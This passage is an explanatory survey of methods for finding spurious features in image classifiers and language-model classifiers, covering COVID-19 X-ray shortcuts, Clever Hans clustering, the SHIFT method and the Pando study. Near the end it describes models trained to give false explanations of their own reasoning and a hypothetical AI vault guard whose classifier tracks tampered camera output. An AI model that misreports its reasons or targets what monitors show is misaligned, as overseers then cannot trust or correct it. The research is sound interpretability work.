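Both approaches rely on experts being able to say what the good reasons are, but birders often identify a bird by an overall impression they call its "jizz". Experienced birders tend to reply "You can just tell" when Hamilton (2026), in *On Jizz and Bird Worlds*, asks how they recognized a distant bird.

Ellis (2011), in *Jizz and the Joy of Pattern Recognition*, studied this skill among British naturalists, mainly people who identify mosses. On one course, a world-renowned expert took her students to a bog and taught them to tell two similar mosses apart by their leaves, which are asymmetrical in one species and symmetrical in the other. None of the students could see the asymmetry through a hand lens. The expert said she did not need to see it, because she recognized the moss instantly by its jizz, but that this would be hard to teach. A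 microscope in the laboratory later showed that the leaf was asymmetrical.

If a practitioner had asked this expert for the expected reasons, she would probably have named the leaf's asymmetry. That is a good reason, and anyone with a microscope can check it, but it isn't how she recognizes the moss. A classifier trained on photographs of the bog couldn't use it either, because the asymmetry would be too small to see. The classifier might be as accurate as the expert, for reasons similar to those she actually relies on, and still use nothing on her list.

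This complicates the wren example, because a network that recognized birds by general shape and posture, as some experts do, could be reliable without using the eyebrow. Its heatmap might well cover the whole bird.

Even experts in the same field may work differently, according to an article in Scienceline (2016). The psychologist Jim Tanaka told Scienceline that experts may take in a whole object at once or concentrate on its most telling details. Two ornithologists could therefore give a practitioner different lists of reasons for the same identification.

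Asking for a verdict afterwards avoids some of this difficulty, because it is easier to recognize a bad reason than to list all the good ones. The paired images helped the dermatologists similarly, since they only had to describe a difference they could see. But a verdict can be as hard to explain as an identification. A botanist who checks other people's records told Ellis that he was suspicious of jizz because "there is no negotiation". He uses it himself, but if challenged, he goes back to features such as the small hairs under a leaf. He has reason to be careful, because experts make many of the misidentifications that reach Britain's Biological Records Centre. If an ornithologist says only that a heatmap "looks wrong", the practitioner should ask for a feature that others can check.

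### What each order costs and misses

A list of expected reasons can be cheap because it can be reused. The ABCDE rule applies to any melanoma classifier, and a field guide already contains most of what an ornithologist would write about wrens. The 600 workers who described rooms and heatmaps for Sharifi Noorian and colleagues earned $1.15 each, about $690 in total, but experts would cost far more.

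The dermatology audit took much more work. Each of the ten image generators took between a week and a month of computing time. The dermatologists spent about half an hour on every 20 pairs, and the audit used 192 photographs for each of five classifiers. If both dermatologists judged all 960 pairs, each spent about 24 hours on them, not counting the time spent screening images. That much work would be hard to justify for a bird app, but it is small compared with the harm that a faulty cancer detector could do.

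An audit without a list of expected features can miss one that is rare in the images it examines; DeGrave and colleagues give the example of patches. Dreyer and colleagues had plasters on their list and searched the whole network for them, so they did not depend on happening to examine a photograph that showed one. But plasters were on the list only because earlier researchers had noticed them in pictures of skin.

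Counterfactual images are also poor at revealing what a classifier does not use. If it did not use asymmetry, the generator would not need to change the mole's shape, and the dermatologists would have no change in shape to write down. Someone would have to compare their notes with the ABCDE rule to see that asymmetry was missing. They could do this after the audit, using a list that dermatologists had published long before, so the practitioner would not need to know the rule when the inspection began.

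## Finding suspect features without an expert

A practitioner without access to an expert, such as a dermatologist or an ornithologist, can still learn a lot about what a model relies on. Several methods find candidate spurious features using little more than the data, the network and some computing time. Confirming that a candidate is spurious requires knowledge of the task or of where the data came from, and the methods differ in when they need it.

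Several research groups have examined, in different ways, networks that look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks as other researchers had done early in the pandemic. Their 408 images of infected patients came from an online collection gathered from figures in scientific papers and other websites. The 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images or the way patients stood, therefore perfectly predicted the disease in the training data. These are the networks in Oh and Jin's example, and they relied partly on the letters that mark left and right.

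### Testing on data from elsewhere

The simplest method uses no explanations. The practitioner measures the network's performance on held-out images from the training sources, then on labelled images from hospitals that contributed no training data. A large drop suggests that the network learned something specific to its training sources. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian X-rays also did badly on the images from the first networks' training sources, although the Valencian images of infected and uninfected patients came from the same region.

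The researchers checked some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models did no better, so the network's complexity did not cause it. The labels might also have meant different things. Images in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have normal lungs. Performance still dropped when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A practitioner with no medical knowledge might not have thought of this check, which was possible only because radiologists had already written notes.

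Without such a check, a drop is hard to interpret. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The best scored 0.78 on AUC (the measure Rieger and colleagues used for skin cancer) in Leeds, which had supplied no training images, and 0.71 in Granada. It detected 65% of the infected patients in Leeds and 30% in Granada.

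But the two places defined infection differently. A radiologist, a respiratory physician and an oncologist helped set the British rule, which counted patients as infected if they tested positive between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it. Granada required a positive test within 24 hours of the X-ray. Its 426 X-rays of infected patients included 76 in which radiologists could see no sign of the disease, and the model missed 99% of those. Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in labels limits what the Spanish result can show.

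A spurious feature that works equally well at the new hospital is more dangerous, because the practitioner sees no drop in performance. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data alone may miss such features. They found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even at new hospitals. If more men than women were infected in both places, a network could use sex to score well in both. Infected patients were also positioned differently from uninfected ones, in a similar way in both collections. The collections therefore partly resemble the case Oh and Jin imagined, in which sick patients lie differently at every hospital. Since half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals and part of the rest was suspect, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of it came from real signs of disease.

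### Splitting the results into groups

A practitioner who has only one collection of images can divide it into groups. In an invented example, a network labels 910 of 1,000 chest X-rays correctly. Staff X-rayed some patients standing and others, usually sicker, in bed.

| Patients | X-rays | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, in bed | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Infected, standing | 40 | 10 | 25% |
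| Not infected, standing | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Not infected, in bed | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |

The network is mostly detecting beds. The average doesn't show this because the two groups on which the network fails make up only a tenth of the X-rays. Splitting the results by position alone wouldn't show it either, since the network is right for 410 of the 460 patients in bed (89%) and 500 of the 540 standing (93%). The failure appears only when the practitioner splits by position and infection together, as Sagawa and colleagues did with backgrounds and birds in Waterbirds. That requires a record of each patient's position and someone who thinks to look at it, as a radiographer probably would.

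Harkness and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data. Hospitals take X-rays from front to back when a patient is in isolation or too ill to get into the standard position. In the training data, 83% of the images of infected patients were taken this way, compared with 65% of the others. The best model wrongly predicted COVID-19 more often on front-to-back images.

The same model had an AUC of 0.79 for people who had never smoked, 0.73 for former smokers and 0.51 for current smokers, which is close to chance. A practitioner can see from this gap where the model fails, but not why. Smokers often have other lung damage, which could obscure COVID-19 or resemble it, and in that case there may be no spurious feature to find. The models also did better for men than for women, and for Black and Asian patients than for white patients. Harkness and colleagues point out that COVID-19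 tended to be more severe in the groups for which the models did better. Severe cases are easier to detect on an X-ray, so severity could explain the difference, rather than a bias in the training data. A practitioner has to know something about the disease to choose between these explanations.

A program can propose the groups, so nobody has to think of them. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models. One model writes a caption for every image. Another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the captions mention, such as a smartphone or a brick wall, and each of these becomes a yes-or-no label for every image. The list omits anything the captions leave out, and a caption is unlikely to mention that an X-ray is slightly blurred. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 200 harmless groups are tested at the usual 5% significance level,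 about ten should look suspicious by chance.

### Sorting a model's reasons

Practitioners can also group images by what the network relied on when it labelled them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) do this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.) The researchers compute a heatmap for every image of a class, shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, and use a clustering program to group similar ones. A person then looks at a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps.

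They applied this to a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and found that it recognized horses in four ways. In one cluster the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other things found at riding events. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they highlighted a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which people had overlooked because nobody looks through a collection of that size. A neural network with similarly good test results relied on the horse and rider instead, so comparing the two models' accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

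Another of their findings is better evidence for the method, because the researchers had already looked at the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything odd about airplanes. Clustering revealed that the network sometimes recognized airplanes by the strips that a program had added at the edges to make the photographs square. In pictures of airplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue.

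After the program forms the clusters, a person still has to judge whether each one shows a good reason for the classification. Anyone can see that a source tag is a bad reason to call something a horse, but hurdles are harder to judge because they are a fair clue in sports photographs and no help in farm photographs. The method also seems best suited to features that stay in one place, as the tag and the strips did. A wren's white eyebrow may be anywhere in the picture, so heatmaps that highlight it could differ too much to form a cluster.

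Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, report that a later method from some of the same researchers could handle ImageNet, but examined only a few spurious features in a subset of 100 classes. They themselves searched all 1,000 classes, sorting the network's internal activity instead of its heatmaps. For each class, they calculated the main ways in which the training photographs differ from one another in the network's last layer before the output. The score for class $k$ on an image $x$ is then a sum:

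$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+c_k$$

Here $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of the *l*-th component, and $c_k$ is the same for every image. For the hummingbird class, one component corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs.

A machine learning researcher then examined ten components for each class. For each component, the researcher saw the five training photographs in which it was strongest, with heatmaps, and an artificial image that a program had altered from plain grey to make the component as strong as possible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the object to be recognized. This took about 45 seconds a class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and 322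 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them. They included graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas.

The number of spurious features found depends heavily on the search criteria. Neuhaus and colleagues report that an earlier search with looser criteria found 630 in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder.

Neuhaus and colleagues also found a way to judge many of these features without an expert. They call a feature harmful if it makes the network name the class even when the object isn't there. They searched a collection of nine million photographs, and Flickr where necessary, for pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. Four networks labelled many of them "hummingbird". Those labels are wrong, even though an ornithologist may well consider a feeder a good clue to hummingbirds. Ordinary test images would not expose the fault, because every test image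 in the hummingbird class contains a hummingbird.

Mistakes on the photographs that showed bees on the feeder are stronger evidence of a fault than mistakes on photographs of an empty feeder. The network must choose one of 1,000 classes, which include "bee" but have no correct answer for an empty feeder. The researchers also selected pictures that networks got wrong, so their results show that the fault exists but not how often it would matter in practice.

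The labeller only had to tell the object from its surroundings, so one researcher could cover everything from koalas to freight cars. Someone following the same rule would miss a network that identified a wren by the wrong part of its plumage, because the heatmap would still be on the bird.

### Changing the suspected feature

Practitioners can test a suspect feature by altering only that part of the image and checking whether the output changes. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

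DeGrave and colleagues ran the marker swap that Oh and Jin cite, with 1,000 random patches as a control. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The swap raised the uninfected patient's log odds by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the infected patient's by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. In another test, moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the images of infected people, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures are for individual X-rays, so they show that the features can change the networks' predictions, but not how often this happens.

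The researchers used medical knowledge before the editing began. Heatmaps had highlighted the markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, and the researchers suspected these areas because radiologists don't routinely use them to look for COVID-19. They cite a published review for this, so a practitioner could have looked it up. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs as well. Generated counterfactual images also changed the markers and edges, but they made the lungs cloudier or clearer too, as the presence or absence of the disease would. Somebody had to know what COVID-19 does to a lung to tell the suspicious changes from the legitimate ones.

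A feature may matter to a model even if removing it from the input leaves the output unchanged. Canizales and colleagues first erased named concepts from the internal activity of image networks. They then took concepts whose erasure had changed the network's answer, such as the sea and freight for a ship, and had an image generator paint them out of the pictures. The network still gave 96% of the edited pictures their original label. Its internal activity continued to register the missing concepts, apparently because it could infer them from the rest of the picture. A practitioner who painted out the sea and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the network did not use it. Internal erasure is also imperfect, because it can alter the strength of other concepts.

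### Contrast and sharpness

Some features are spread over a whole image, so nobody can cut them out and a heatmap can't mark them. An X-ray's sharpness and contrast, for example, depend on the machine, its software and the settings the technician chooses. If infected and uninfected patients' images come from different machines, a network can use these qualities to tell the two groups apart. Sharpness and contrast are also hard to remove by other means, because the signs of disease are patterns of light and dark too.

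Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, avoid this problem by testing the data before anyone trains a model on it. They randomly divided 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings into two equal groups and changed the contrast of one group. Then they trained a network, a "shortcut detective", to tell the groups apart. Because the groups did not differ in disease, the network could learn only the contrast. They trained other detectives for sharpness in the same way.

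The researchers then tested each detective in two ways on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the images of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and period. On the original images, a detective should be unable to separate the two groups, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the detectives separated the groups perfectly. The first test matters more because COVID-19 can cloud the lungs, and a detective that reacted to this would raise false alarms.

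In COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, the detectives could partly separate infected from uninfected patients, with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. In three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers then trained a COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and compared their AUCs:

| Training data | Test images from the same collection | Three outside collections |
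|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

A practitioner who chose between these classifiers by how well each did on its own test images would have picked the one that was nearly useless elsewhere. The detectives show that contrast and sharpness differ between the two groups in COVIDx, but they don't show that the classifier used those differences. Other differences in the collection could explain some of the drop.

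A detective can also find only the quality that someone has trained it to find. Zhang and colleagues mostly work in medical physics, where people know how X-ray machines vary. A lung specialist could know far more about COVID-19 and never think to check image sharpness. A practitioner who isn't a physicist could still get the idea by reading about past failures. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists scanner properties and hospital identifiers among the features that medical image models exploit.

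Cropping X-rays to the lungs removes most markers but doesn't change contrast or sharpness. Harkness and colleagues tried it with their three best models and found no overall improvement. Among patients whose pneumonia status the researchers knew, the best model's error rate rose from 40% to 51%.

### AI models in place of an expert

General AI models can now describe a picture and answer questions about it, so a practitioner might ask one to propose suspicious features or to judge them. *UNBOX* (2026) takes the first approach, for classifiers whose inner workings the practitioner can't see. A program repeatedly revises a written prompt for generating images, using only the classifier's output probabilities as feedback, until the images strongly activate the class. The words that accumulate in the prompt suggest what the classifier responds to. For the class "daisy", the method pointed to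 the background vegetation rather than the shape of the flower. A practitioner can ask a botanist about this finding or look it up, but whether the vegetation is a bad reason depends on where people will photograph their daisies.

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, also leave the judgement to an AI model. They trained a network to recognize arthritis in knee X-rays after adding the letter L or R to 50% of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of the images of arthritic ones. A program divides the brightest parts of each heatmap into regions. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then receives the X-ray, the regions, the correct label and a short human-written description of the class. It explains whether each region is relevant, and a second step turns the explanation into a yes or a no. The researchers then retrain the network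 with a penalty for using the rejected regions, similar to Rieger and colleagues' penalty for wrong reasons.

They tried three models as the judge. The table gives the share of rejected regions that contained part of a letter, and the improvement in the network's accuracy on its worst combination of letter and disease.

| Model | Rejected regions that contained a letter | Gain on the worst group |
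|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

GPT-5's perfect score means that it rejected nothing by mistake, but it may still have missed some letters. A judge that rejected a single letter and overlooked the rest would also score 100%. The gain on the worst group suggests that GPT-5 found many of the letters.

Recognizing that a letter is not part of a knee takes only common sense, as the snow behind the wolves did. Koebler and colleagues write that the AI model could not judge which part of the knee matters, and that they did not intend it to. In their human check, eighteen people who had a background in data science and were familiar with medical imaging agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time. GPT-4o therefore judges such regions much as data scientists do, but we don't know from this check whether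 a radiologist would agree with either.

The difference could matter in Koebler and colleagues' other experiment, on photographs of skin. They were trying to remove a spurious feature, plasters, but GPT-4o also rejected regions outside the lesion that contained no plaster. They see this as an advantage, because it also discourages the network from using shadows and reflections that nobody had listed. But it would also penalize the use of brown spots in the surrounding skin, which the audit of five skin classifiers left as an open question, and nobody would have asked a dermatologist first.

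Canizales and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a broader job, sorting concepts. The prompt told it to act as an expert in computer vision, not in ships or farming, and gave "wet" as an example of a concept relevant to ships. Yet the paper names water in pictures of ships as a spurious concept. Gemini could therefore have followed its instructions and still disagreed with the people who wrote them. A more capable model would not settle this, because the prompt doesn't specify where anyone will use the classifier. The paper doesn't mention any check of the sorting by people who know about ships or crops.

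A fairer test of these substitutes would use features that informed and uninformed people judge differently, such as brown spots beside a mole or X-rays taken from front to back. Researchers could give an AI model and several specialists the same list of these features and a description of where the classifier will be used, then check whether the AI model agrees with the specialists as often as the specialists agree with one another.

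## Judging a language model's internal features by common sense

A practitioner who suspects that a model relies on a spurious feature can often find data in which that feature does not predict the right answer, such as photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. The AI researcher Samuel Marks has asked what to do when no such data are available. In Marks's problem, two classifiers give the same answer to every input the practitioner can test, but only one does so for the intended reasons.

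### Two classifiers with identical answers

Call the inputs available for testing $D_a$, and the wider range on which people will use the classifier $D$. The two classifiers satisfy

$$C_1(x)=C_2(x)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }D_a$$

but disagree on some other inputs in $D$. The practitioner has to work out which will be more accurate there. An accuracy score compares a classifier's answers with the correct labels, so both get the same score on $D_a$, however many examples the practitioner collects from it. Splitting the results into groups fails for the same reason. The classifiers differ only in how they reach their answers, so the practitioner has to find out what each one relies on and judge whether it should.

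This problem would arise in Oh and Jin's imagined hospitals, where sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones. If radiologists could obtain and label even a few X-rays of sick patients in the healthy posture, they could settle the matter without an explanation. Marks accepts that practitioners should usually try to get better data first. The problem remains when they can't, perhaps because it would mean moving sick patients between hospitals, or because nobody knows which answer is right.

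### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a small example of the problem and a method for solving it, called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as it processed each person's biography. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by using either profession or gender.

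The researchers kept back a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. A little algebra shows how it treated the people it had never seen in training. Let $a$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, for whom gender and profession call for the same answer. Let $b$ be the share of female professors and male nurses whose profession it gets right. It must follow gender for the rest of them, so

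$$\frac{a+b}{2}=0.619\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=0.874$$

This gives $a\approx 0.99$ and $b\approx 0.25$. The classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people in its training data and wrong about three-quarters of the others.

To find out why without using the balanced set, Marks and colleagues needed to read the language model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers, or neurons, rarely have a meaning that people can recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites the list as a sum of separate internal features:

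$$h=s_1w_1+s_2w_2+\dots+s_nw_n+c+r$$

Here $h$ is the activity, $w_1$ is the fixed pattern for the first internal feature, and $s_1$ is how strongly that feature is active in the text. The constant $c$ is the same for every text, and $r$ is the part the tool does not capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variation. Training pushes the tool to use only a few features at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can name.

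Next, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label would change if they set each internal feature to zero. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most strongly in the Pile, a large general collection of text. They also checked which words the language model became more or less likely to produce when they removed the feature.

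They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of the 55 was active on words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that was active on "nurse" and "RN". In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The table compares the results on the balanced set with those of several alternatives. Its last column gives the accuracy for profession in whichever of the four groups it was lowest.

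| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Limited to 20 expected concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
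| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the features were removed and the classifier was retrained, it was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, though slightly less accurate on its worst group. Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them using labelled examples from the balanced set, which a practitioner in Marks's problem would not have.

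The row for 20 expected concepts offers a rare comparison between listing good reasons in advance and inspecting the model first. The researchers listed words related to the two professions, such as "clinic", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trained a classifier that could use only a biography's similarity to those words. It did much better than the original classifier but worse than the one they had inspected and edited. They tested only one list on one small model, so a better list might have done as well as inspection.

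The method depends heavily on features that people can interpret. The researchers gave up on applying their own judgement to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Other machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated the 30 most influential features in this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. A more general group might have found the features harder to interpret.

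### Why common sense was enough

The people judging the features didn't need to know what nurses or professors do at work to see that "née" is irrelevant to a person's job. In the terms of Chen and colleagues' theorem, they had intuitions about the task, but only ones that most adults share.

They also had to know what the classifier was for. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that the classifier now relied mainly on profession. On balanced data, its answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. Karvonen and colleagues needed a larger fault to remove, so they reversed the task, treating gender as the right answer and profession as the spurious feature. With the best autoencoder, removing features related to profession raised the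 accuracy for gender to 83%. A feature for nursing was therefore a good reason in one experiment and a spurious one in the other, so a person could not judge it from its description without knowing the task.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing in advance what they are. But they planted the gender signal and judged the features themselves, so they already knew what the flaw was. This probably made little difference here, since anyone who found gender in most of the influential features would have become suspicious, but it could matter a great deal with a subtler flaw. Someone who already suspected gender could have tested the classifier without an autoencoder, by changing the names and pronouns in a few biographies. SHIFT would therefore be most useful for a flaw that nobody suspects in advance but that is obvious to anyone who reads the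 features.

Critics have also questioned whether the experiment did without the missing data. The researchers interpreted the features using text from the Pile, which presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors. If a feature is active on "she" in a passage about a professor, the reader learns that it tracks gender and not nursing. The training biographies could not have shown this, because every woman in them was a nurse. Marks distinguishes a strict version of the problem, in which the practitioner sees only inputs on which the classifiers agree, from a relaxed one, in which the practitioner may also see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but without the right labels. The critics think SHIFT comes closer to solving the relaxed version.

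Marks answers that the biographies alone would have been about as informative. A feature that is active only on female pronouns would have stood out in them too. Strictly, it might be active on "she" only when the person is a nurse, but Marks considers that too strange to take seriously. The experiment did not test Marks's claim, and the argument for it relies on common sense about which concepts a language model is likely to have. Marks concedes that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

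### What is true and what people believe

Marks also describes a case in which the method would probably fail. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether intelligent people believe them. The two give the same answers on statements that people can check reliably. They differ only on statements that people are mistaken about, and nobody can supply the correct labels for those.

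Suppose a practitioner finds a feature inside the second classifier that is active on "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" and inactive on "the sun orbits the earth". The feature could stand for truth or for what educated people believe, and every example the practitioner can judge fits both descriptions. Practitioners currently interpret internal features mostly by looking at which texts activate them and which words they promote. This is also a test on inputs and outputs, so it has the same difficulty as testing the whole classifier. A physicist could check more statements, but would be no better at judging the ones that physicists get wrong.

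Common sense could still catch some faults in such a classifier. If it judged whether a statement is true using a feature for how clever the questioner seems, anyone could object, because the facts don't depend on who is asking. But a classifier could track human belief without using a feature so easy to spot.

Marks therefore proposes looking for problems in which the bad feature is obviously suspicious, even if the task is beyond people. For example, suppose an AI system guards a vault, and its owners rely on cameras to tell whether the contents are safe. A good classifier predicts whether the contents are safe, and a bad one predicts whether the cameras will show them as safe. Their predictions differ if someone tampers with the cameras, perhaps in a way too sophisticated for the owners to notice. Marks expects the bad classifier to depend on features about the cameras in every case, and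 the good one to work without them. The owners could then reject a classifier that relied on such features without understanding how the tampering worked.

This would extend common sense to some tasks that no expert can do, but the example may be less clear-cut than gender and profession. If much of the classifier's evidence comes from the cameras, a good classifier would also benefit from features about them, for instance to discount a blurred picture. The owners would have to distinguish a feature that helps it interpret the evidence from one that makes the cameras' output its goal. Marks also proposes interpreting a feature by its interactions with other features in the network, as well as by the texts that activate it. That might help with this distinction, and perhaps with the one between truth and belief, but it would require better methods than those in the SHIFT experiment.

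### Automated versions of SHIFT

A person can read 67 features in an afternoon but not hundreds of thousands, so researchers have tried using a language model to judge them. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five passages that activated each feature most strongly and the words the feature promoted. Claude scored each feature from 0 to 4 on how closely it related to each of several concepts, such as gender or nursing. A program then removed the influential features that Claude had scored as unrelated to the intended concept.

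The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised their instructions where the model disagreed with them. Afterwards, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, these values mean agreement on 72% and 79% of the features. That is modest for a distinction chosen because it is easy, especially since the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to improve the instructions. The model tended to miss real connections, so the researchers counted even a score of 1 as a connection. A newer model would probably agree with people more often, as newer models did when judging letters on knee X-rays.

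Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into one of eight standard tests for comparing autoencoders, and dropped the judge altogether to avoid its cost and possible biases. They instead train a second classifier to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and remove the internal features that contribute most to its predictions. The autoencoder's score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

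$$S=\frac{A_{\text{removed}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{original}}}$$

The three values of $A$ are the accuracy on the intended label after removal, the accuracy before removal, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that label. By this measure, the features that Marks and colleagues removed by judgement would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Because the SAEBench test uses the spurious label, it measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates gender from profession once someone has named gender as the problem and labelled examples of it. The score no longer depends on whether a person or a language model would have recognized the problem. In their earlier paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the judge were closely correlated across autoencoders (r = 0.81). This supports omitting the judge when ranking autoencoders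 on gender and profession, where the judgement is easy, but it provides little evidence about cases where the judgement is difficult.

The test may not even rank autoencoders well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's authors, applied a version of it to artificial data in which the true internal features were known. A perfect autoencoder, built from those true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features at a time, better autoencoders tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). With the usual ten features the correlation was 0.65, but on a real language model the scores of two out of four autoencoders fell as their training went on. Chanin advises against using the test. These results don't undermine the original experiment, because Marks and colleagues measured its success directly on balanced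 biographies, but they do mean that a rising score on the automated test is poor evidence that SHIFT is becoming easier to apply.

Using a language model to judge features would save labour, but on tasks beyond human expertise it would not solve the problem of telling features that represent truth from features that represent human belief. People can check the judging model's decisions about gender against their own. They would have no similar way to check which features it labelled as truth and which as belief, and it might itself have learned to say what people find convincing.

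### Models that explain themselves honestly, falsely or not at all

SHIFT also assumes that practitioners can identify which internal features matter. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how well various tools do this when a model's own account of its reasons may be missing or false. They trained 720 copies of a language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model uses ten facts about the situation to decide whether a request to an AI system violates policy. A rule might lead it to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, regardless of the other seven facts.

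A third of the models also learned to explain their answers honestly. Another third learned to give a false explanation that named only irrelevant facts, and the rest learned to give no explanation. The inspector, an AI system, saw ten inputs with the model's answers and usually the output of one tool. It then tried to work out the rule and predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The table gives the inspector's average accuracy for rules that used one to four facts.

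| Extra information | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

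Asking the model worked best when the model was honest. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching consistently helped. Both estimate how strongly the answer depends on each fact, much as some heatmaps do for pixels. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates a network's intermediate activity into words) and circuit tracing (which follows influences from one internal feature to another) did not reliably improve on the ten examples alone.

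Zhong and colleagues included the row for asking the model because a tool can seem useful when a simple question would have revealed as much. They prove a limit on what any tool can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy an inspector could achieve with the information in brackets, where $D$ is the examples, $V$ is the model's own explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. The term $I$ measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$, beyond what the inspector could learn from the rest. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't improve the inspector's predictions.

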